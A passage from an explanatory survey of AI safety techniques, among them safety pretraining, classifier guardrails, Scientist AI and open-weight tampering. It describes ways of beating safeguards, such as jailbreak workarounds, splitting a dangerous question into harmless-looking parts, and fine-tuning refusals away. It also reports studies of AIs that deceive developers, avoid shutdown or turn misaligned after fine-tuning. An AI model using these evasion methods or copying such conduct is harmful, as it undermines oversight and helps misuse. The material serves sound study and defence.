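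Starting early did not harm general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2%, 36.7% and 35.6% for the three starting points, in order, and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. The study supports including safety material in pretraining, but it gives no reason to require it from the first token.

### Safe text and unsafe conclusions

Li and colleagues think that neither rewriting nor filtering stops a model from working out harmful answers from harmless text. The real web is too messy to show this cleanly, so they invented a small world of drugs and their effects. In it, a text may say that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. A text may also start from a desired effect, such as lower blood pressure, and name a drug that produces it. The only thing a text may not do is start from a dangerous effect and name a drug that causes it.

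The researchers trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of this world's text. A model trained on a version without any examples of the forbidden step could still put the step together from the two permitted kinds of text. It answered 30.6% of forbidden questions when the researchers wrote the first words of its reply, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the forbidden examples as warnings gave higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect reduced both rates almost to zero, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

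Their own method cuts each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier inserts a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. The text ends after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same format, and the finished model judges its own answer as it writes. Each verdict refers to the passage just before it, whereas SafeLM's tags appear at random positions and can come before the harm they mark. In the invented world, the method reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on ordinary questions.

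Li and colleagues then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared it with a model that learned to write verdicts only in post-training. The model that learned verdicts in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, against 80.4% for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both models withstood harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning weakened the habit of writing verdicts quickly in the model that had learned it only in post-training, and more slowly in the other. This is a fairer test of starting early than SafeLM's comparison of tags, because both models learned the same format.

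The good results depend on a provider's help, however. The researchers assumed that a company hosts the model, mixes about 30 of its own examples into any customer's fine-tuning data, and makes every answer begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, performance fell apart:

| Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | Provider in control | Nobody in control |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data | 0% | 20.75% |
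| Harmful data | 7% | 79.5% |

The right-hand column describes an open-weight model. At 79.5%, the safeguard is no longer useful, and Li and colleagues say that open fine-tuning is still an unsolved problem for their method. Adding a short line of reasoning to each verdict helped against prompts but not against fine-tuning.

### Text about well-behaved AI

A safe model must refuse harmful requests and also behave well when it could deceive its developers or avoid a shutdown. The web has many stories in which an AI does deceive its developers or avoid a shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns from such text how to expect an AI to behave.

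The researchers used a language model to help write 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. For each of 2,671 scenarios, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice and picks the good option. These documents made up about 1% of the pretraining text of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. For other versions of the model, the text included documents about badly behaved AI or had most discussion of AI filtered out.

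| Share of misaligned choices by the base model | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the filter, which removed about 9% of all documents. All the models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the models were told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the one trained with good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

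This post-training was a weak baseline because its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous requests, and rarely with deception or the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at the same scenarios might have closed much of the gap. The added text slightly reduced general ability, by between 2 and 4 percentage points on average over seven tests.

As with SafeLM, the material did not have to be included from the start. When Tice and colleagues added it only in the final 1% of training, using about a tenth as much, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on it throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model instead of training a new one.

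### What a two-way choice can measure

The ordinary base model made misaligned choices 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The other model's improvement may partly come from learning to recognise which of the two options a text about good AI would favour. That falls some way short of a tendency that would guide an AI through a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple and that models of this size can't be tested on realistic ones.

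Memorisation alone can't explain the results on scenarios without matching documents, but those scenarios came from the same question writer and covered the same sort of risk. The effect was much weaker when the researchers instead used fiction, with kind and steadfast AI companions written into old novels. They suggest the main reason for the difference may be that their earlier documents closely resembled the test. The test also didn't include requests for harmful help, so it doesn't show whether this kind of pretraining makes a model harder to jailbreak.

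Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning after post-training. The first used about 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Every model still behaved roughly as it had after post-training, without the drift back towards pretraining that elasticity predicts. This was also true of the ordinary model, trained without the added text, so the result can't show that the text made the good behaviour more durable.

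The second kind used narrowly harmful data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Other researchers had found that such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All the models here showed this effect, and the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI was no more resistant than the rest. After training on the risky financial advice, it recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

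### Passing safety from one model to another

Safety pretraining is expensive, and it protects only the model that goes through it. Shang and colleagues tried to pass SafeLM's robustness on to models with ordinary pretraining. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's predictions.

The student writes its own continuation of a prompt taken from SafeLM's safety texts. At each position, training reduces the KL divergence of the student's next-token probabilities from the teacher's, given the same text so far, over the student's most likely tokens. Suppose the student has drifted into a harmful passage and would continue it with probability 70%, turn away from it with 10% and do something else with 20%, while the teacher's probabilities are 10%, 70% and 20%. The divergence is then about 1.17. It falls to about 0.05 once the student's probabilities reach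 20%, 60% and 20%. A second part of the loss, with a weight of 30%, trains the student on ordinary instructions and refusals so that it stays useful.

It matters that the student writes the texts, because SafeLM seldom starts a harmful passage and so its own texts contain few examples of how to get out of one. When the student writes, the teacher can correct the mistakes the student makes. Ordinary safety training provides similarly few examples of getting out of a harmful passage.

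| | Attack success before mathematics fine-tuning | Afterwards | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, taught on SafeLM's texts | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, taught by a model without safety pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on its own texts | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

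Fine-tuning raised the successful student's rate by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for ordinary safety training, and the student kept its general ability. Both parts of the method were necessary, since the student gained no lasting benefit from a teacher without safety pretraining or from training only on SafeLM's own texts.

This complicates the case for teaching safe conduct during pretraining. The student learned its more durable refusals after ordinary pretraining, so a model can acquire some of this robustness late. Someone still had to pretrain the teacher, but only once and at a small size.

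The benefit shrank when the student came from another model family. Llama models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the researchers had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. After fine-tuning on mathematics, attack success was 11.6% for a Llama student with 3 billion parameters and 11.9% for one with 8 billion, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% with ordinary safety training instead.

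The SmolLM2 student lost its advantage at a smaller share of harmful data than SafeLM did. On the separate set of questions the researchers used for this test, the student answered 21.4% after pure mathematics fine-tuning, compared with 38.4% for the ordinary model. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the figures were 51.0% and 57.4%. When a fifth or more was harmful, there was no difference. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher available, so it isn't clear whether a stronger one would pass on more.

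They also used distillation to remove knowledge, with a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter model that already knew the biology as the student. Distillation lowered the student's score to 31.3% on the version of the biosecurity test that hides the answer options, where guessing gives 25%. Fine-tuning on mathematics then raised the score only to 32.0%. A standard method of removing knowledge lowered the score further, to 28.1%, but it rose to 36.3% after fine-tuning. The distilled model also lost about 5.5 points of general ability. They did not fine-tune it on biology papers, as an attacker trying to recover the knowledge would.

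## Proposals for systems designed to be safe from the start

Developers who filter dangerous knowledge out of the training text, or teach safe conduct during pretraining, still train a network to predict human writing and then to please the people who rate its answers. Some researchers think this way of building AI is itself a mistake that better data can't correct.

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says engineers should make safe AI, meaning systems built with a mathematical guarantee of safety. He objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because it implies that the system already exists and safety researchers then have to fix it, as if an alien spaceship had landed and someone had to make its contents harmless. By Russell's standard, RLHF and most of the repairs to it take the wrong approach, because they try to fix a system that has already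 been built.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

AI research has mostly followed what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model, in which a system optimises a fixed, known objective. But people can't state their objectives completely, so a machine told only to prevent climate change might do it by eliminating the people who cause it. Russell sees a different problem with language models. People write in pursuit of goals, so a network that learns to imitate their writing will probably acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself.

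His alternative is a machine that has to act in people's interests but is uncertain what those interests are. He formulates this as an *assistance game* with at least one human player and one machine.

A machine that is uncertain whether its actions will benefit people has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it calculates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person can veto the action, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −10, and the average rises to 6. If the machine were certain the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking. The same reasoning can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

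The calculation assumes that the person knows which case is true and vetoes only the bad one, an assumption that fails with a malicious user. Someone who asks for help with a poisoning is expressing a real preference, and a machine that served only this user would have reason to help. To refuse, the machine has to consider the victim's preferences too and detect any lies about what the user intends. Russell lists games with many people and many machines among the problems that still need work.

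By 2024, researchers had an assistance-game system that could help a person build things in the video game Minecraft while working out what that person was trying to make. Russell said such systems were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that share three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. This guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

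If the guarantee covered every possible input, no prompt could make the system violate it. This would be a much stronger defence than training against known attacks, but someone has to write the specification first. Russell concedes that "safe" is too general to define and depends on context and culture. He instead proposes a short list of red lines that developers would have to prove their systems can't cross, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. The last is much harder to state formally than the first two, which software can often detect, because whether an answer helps a terrorist depends on what it means and who reads it.

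The world model is another weak point. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, provided the world model is adequate. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the upper limit on the overall chance of a violation rises to about 1%, which is 10,000 times higher.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and where possible it should overestimate the range of effects. That seems workable for a machine with a few well-understood controls. But a chatbot affects the world through what its readers do, and if its world model assumed the worst about every reader, it would have to refuse many ordinary chemistry questions.

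Engineers can already verify some software this way. Russell cites proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that the computer checks before running it. He also says companies have chosen an AI technology that nobody can make such high-confidence statements about.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

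*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Its core is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. The training data separates facts from claims. Measurements, program results and mathematical proofs count as facts, while most other text is recorded as something someone said. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false, although it is true that he wrote it. The Predictor has to explain why people make claims, and doesn't learn to make the same claims itself.

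Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. RLHF lacks this property because it rewards a rater's approval, which is an effect of the answer. The researchers think chatbots acquire goals that nobody specified by imitating people and seeking their approval.

The Predictor has no moral scruples, so a separate program decides which answers to release. It asks the Predictor how likely some harm H is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, and computes

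risk increase = max( 0, logit Q(H | released) − logit Q(H | withheld) ), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the program withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the log-odds of harm would rise by about 3.75, which makes the odds 42 times higher, and the user would get no prediction.

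The designers still have to define H. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the filter. The Predictor can also account for several readings of an ambiguous definition, which lets the filter be cautious. This works as long as nothing is searching for gaps in the definition, but users who write workarounds are searching for them.

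### Persuading a Predictor

A persuasive prompt should have less effect on this design than on a chatbot. LawZero says the system would treat an instruction to ignore its rules as a fact about what someone wrote. It would treat a cover story the same way. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a dangerous question mean harm. If 90% of those people and 30% of the others claim to be researchers, an ideal Predictor that reads this claim would raise its estimate that the user means harm from 2% to 5.8%.

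The Predictor is not trained to follow instructions, which removes most of the conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, still applies, because a real network only approximates the ideal and could underestimate the harm when a question takes an unusual form. LawZero says this needs more study. Bengio and colleagues expect partial resistance to adversarial queries but do not cover them in their formal argument.

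Someone could also split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. If the threshold is 0.1 and each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09, the filter releases all of them. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4.5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 90. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers can combine into a larger risk. They suggest setting a risk budget for the whole series but leave the details to future work.

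### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem concerns hidden goals. It considers all the Predictors that training might produce and bounds the probability of getting a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by similar training loss. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The short proof applies the limit within each group, then averages over the groups. The hard part is showing that R and C are small, and the researchers say neither can be computed directly in practice.

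The researchers argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and has to misjudge 10,000 messages for the harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In existing chat models, the errors would be far from independent because a few directions in the activations affect many kinds of refusal, so one fault could cause thousands of errors at once.

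The researchers suggest looking for dangerous Predictors at each level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the argument doesn't cover deliberate human misuse, which refusals in today's chatbots are meant to prevent.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is still theoretical. The 2026 paper lists the requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm and leaves testing to future work. In late November 2026, LawZero listed one experimental study among its research. The study tested whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, none of them a Scientist AI, could detect disturbances to their own activations.

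The organisation had about 40 employees in July 2026, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. That month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, as LawZero (2026) reported. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

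### Guarantees and altered weights

A safety guarantee applies to a particular system run in a particular way. Someone who changes the weights, or the program around them, has a different system that the guarantee doesn't cover. A better proof wouldn't help, because the changed system no longer meets the proof's assumptions.

The owner of an assistance-game machine could replace its uncertain objective with a fixed one, and the owner of a guaranteed safe system could run it without the verifier. The owner of Scientist AI could remove the filter that withholds answers without retraining anything, because the filter is separate code. The Predictor would then estimate whether a dangerous procedure works, and a more accurate Predictor would be more useful to an attacker.

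Retraining would also remove the basis of LawZero's theorem. C is small only if nothing in training rewards harm, and an attacker would choose training data that rewards it. With R at one in a billion, C could then be as high as a billion, which would raise the theorem's upper bound on the probability of danger to 100%.

Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero say that people could misuse Scientist AI and that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that includes independent verification and operational controls. Whoever runs the system has to keep those controls in place.

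For released weights, then, a design helps only if it leaves an ability out or makes it hard to restore. Filtering the training data can do this for knowledge, at least for a while. A Predictor also leaves out the ability to hold conversations or carry out plans, but adding those abilities might take little training. Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into an assistant with 1,000 examples, and a Predictor that can forecast what people say and do already has much of what it would need. LawZero hasn't published a measurement of how much training this would take.

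Leaving out dangerous knowledge would also conflict with using the Predictor as a guardrail, because it needs the relevant chemistry knowledge to estimate whether a procedure makes a toxin. A developer would have to choose between removing that knowledge to make the weights safer to release and keeping it so that the guardrail works.

Russell suggests building the safety check into hardware so that a guarantee would apply wherever the software runs. Computers would run only programs that came with a proof of safety, so an altered model would need a new proof. To speed up the switch to new hardware, he would also require that software not run on machines without the check. Until the switch is complete, an attacker could use existing chips. The scheme also needs a definition of safety precise enough for a proof, and nobody has supplied one for dangerous advice.

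### Whether safe designs can compete

Companies object that rules requiring high-confidence safety statements would be impossible to meet and would let China take the lead. Russell replies that the difficulty comes from the technology they chose. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers, then complains when the regulator asks for proof that the birds won't eat them. The analogy is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the companies, but it doesn't show that a provably safe system could do what a language model does. For a narrower range of work, he proposes AI that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. Such a system couldn't misreport its results, and he thinks it could be enormously valuable.

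LawZero says that Scientist AI has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the same honest estimates provide both. Bengio and colleagues make a weaker claim in their paper, where they show accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computation and say that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions.

Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, and that it might later build a model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. A good guardrail would be useful, but the conventional chatbot underneath would still have all the weaknesses in its weights.

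## 2025 and 2026: guarded services and released weights

Companies already put guardrails around their hosted chatbots, though simpler ones than LawZero has in mind. A provider can train its model to consult written rules, use other models to screen every exchange, pass risky requests to a weaker model and watch accounts for misuse. If a developer publishes the weights, the training is the only one of these protections that goes with them, and whoever runs the model can change it.

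### Reasoning over written rules

Under RLHF, a model never sees the rules it is meant to follow and has to infer them from judgements about answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some of the failures of safety training to this and to ordinary chatbots having to answer instantly, even when a request is borderline. OpenAI's o-series models, starting with o1, write out a chain of thought, or working notes, before they answer. Deliberative alignment trains them to use these notes to apply OpenAI's safety policies.

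OpenAI started with a reasoning model that it had trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gave this model prompts on sensitive subjects along with the relevant policy, which people had written, and collected answers whose reasoning referred to the policy. No people wrote example answers. Another model, which could also read the policy, screened out the weaker answers. OpenAI then deleted the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the first model on the remaining examples, so it had to memorize the rules. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model that could read the policy scored the answers.

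In OpenAI's tests, o1 balanced resisting workarounds with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one published example, o1 decodes an encoded request, identifies it as a trick, and refuses. GPT-4 had answered about a third of such requests in the 2023 tests. In the published example, o1 uses its full ability to decide whether to answer, but one example doesn't show how often it does so.

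All of this training comes after pretraining, so safety training added this late can evidently be less crude than it was in 2023. It still builds on the same kind of base model, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to that base model. The model's memorised rules are also stored in its weights, so further fine-tuning could presumably weaken them like any other refusal training.

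### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic added a safeguard that doesn't rely on the chatbot's judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two separate models, one that checks prompts and another that checks answers as the chatbot writes them. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written description of what is forbidden and allowed. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

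*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first system used 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day would refuse 38,000 of them. The answer classifier was also not given the question, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier* that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run. They reduced the compute by using two stages, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and a better one checks only what the first one flags. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

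In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads the chatbot's own activations:

p = σ( w · h + b )

Here h is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are learned numbers, σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The chatbot already computes h to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model the researchers use as an example, the probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

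Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, an ordinary loss would pull the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's loss by exp(z), where z is the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability. A token with a score of 3 counts about 403 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore rate the shared opening as harmless while adding little to the loss, and training concentrates on the point where the answer becomes dangerous. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't stop an answer.

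When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores as 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier. If the probe's score is 1 (a probability of 73%) and the classifier's is −2 (12%), the combined score is −0.35 (41%). The combined score worked better than either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

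To test these systems, Anthropic paid people to look for *universal* workarounds, single strategies that get detailed answers to many questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a workaround as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| | Relative computing cost | High-risk workarounds per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
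|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier. The final system still uses about 29 times less compute than the older design. False refusals fell by less than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because the older design's rate was only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison.

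The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found 13 high-risk workarounds in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final one. If the two systems were equally easy to beat, testers would find 3.7 workarounds on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. In an estimated 1,736 hours, no tester found a workaround that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. No one in the paid programme found one for the two-stage version without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

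Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two workarounds of the type that got past the older system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The difference between the two workarounds worries the researchers, who expect that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less. An attacker who has only one question also doesn't need a workaround that works on six questions. These classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction, so they would leave a request for a scam email to the model's ordinary refusals.

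### Weaker models, registration and closed accounts

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. If the safeguards flag a harmless request by mistake, the user still gets an answer. This does less damage than a refusal would, so the provider can set the safeguards to flag more requests. Sending requests to the weaker model protects against misuse only to the extent that this model lacks the dangerous ability.

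Providers can also decide who gets their strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Account monitoring relies on attackers usually needing many attempts to find a workaround. Suppose the classifiers flag 5% of a persistent attacker's messages and 0.05% of everyone else's. After 1,000 messages, the attacker has about 50 flags, while an ordinary user usually has one or none. The provider can close the attacker's account long before the attacker makes the hundreds of thousands of attempts that Anthropic allowed its paid testers.

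Attackers can open new accounts, though. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that federal investigations found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models. Some dangerous use also gets through. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to the September 2026 revelation that Claude had been used in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Such use of a hosted model at least passes through computers the provider controls.

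### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal workaround. In December 2025 it reported that this had risen roughly 40-fold across several generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025). The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the institute found some way around every system it tested, and that protection varied between companies.

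So light rewording can no longer revive a patched prompt on the best-guarded services. An expert, or anyone who can hire one, can still find a workaround in several hours. Once someone has shared it, as with DAN, other people may need only minutes to use it, though the provider can then patch it.

In 2026, companies differed widely in how well their models resisted attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions and estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, but the estimated cost was less than $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. xAI and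 Google could therefore improve their models' defences without new research, but until they do, an attacker can choose one of those models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

None of these outer layers protects a model once its weights are released. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that people would remove the refusals and asked what the models could do without them. That assumption was sensible, given TamperBench's results.

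Wallace and colleagues call their method *malicious fine-tuning*. They trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained another on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared computer system to find a hidden piece of text. They aimed to make each version as capable as possible in its field, so this was a much stronger attack than fine-tuning on a few harmful answers, which mainly makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

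OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could raise the larger model to OpenAI's High level of capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered versions stayed below that level, even when trained with the company's own advanced software. The second was whether the release would substantially advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most tests, some existing open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to those abilities, and say that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

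One strength of the method is that its conclusion doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses any requests. It also simulates a strong attacker, since few real ones have training resources like OpenAI's. Its main weakness is that it tests a permanent release only once. Fine-tuning methods and the software that turns models into agents keep improving, so a later attacker may get more out of the same weights.

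Comparing new models with existing open models also allows risk to build up over successive releases. If every developer may release a model that is 5% more dangerous than any already available, ten such releases in succession raise the level of danger by 63%, although each increase looks marginal. OpenAI's fixed High threshold guards against this, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision. The tests also covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, leaving out fraud, harassment and most of the other things that a model without refusals would help with.

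### GLM-5.3

A year later, Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3, a model much closer to the frontier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it in controlled environments specifically to find security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At first only selected security partners could use it. After two weeks of safety evaluation with them, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model. The delay gave a few defenders a head start but did not permanently restrict anyone else's use of the model.

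*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the released model. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. So an attacker may not have to change GLM-5.3's weights. The tests compared a model on its own with a guarded service, which is also how attackers would encounter the two.

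*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the result of this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far.

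Moonshot AI has the same problem as Z.ai. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* quotes a joint US and UK government analysis that found the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The same analysis rated leading Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones in offensive ability. The AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A provider that restricts a dangerous ability to registered customers may therefore gain only about half a year before a model without such restrictions has it too.

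### Models with the safeguards taken out

Most people who want an open model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified, instead of fine-tuning one themselves. Stokel-Walker's article for Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), reported that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), examined 8,608 repositories on the site and described a growing number of such models.

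The count of 6,500 relies on labels that uploaders choose. It doesn't show how many of the models are capable enough to be dangerous, how many are copies of one another, or how often people use them. The labels aren't always quite accurate either. One altered version of GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5% of harmful requests in its maker's own tests.

Removing the safeguards of a model this large costs a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. That is more than the 20 cents Qi and colleagues spent on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but not much by the standards of organised crime. It is even easier to buy access to a model that someone else has altered. On 31 August 2026, the same month that Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a start-up announced a version with the refusals removed, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media, 2026). The start-up aims the service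 at developers who find models such as Claude Fable 5 too cautious, and recommends it for security testing. The service still blocks text about the sexual abuse of children and about self-harm, but someone who runs an altered copy at home has no reason to add such limits.

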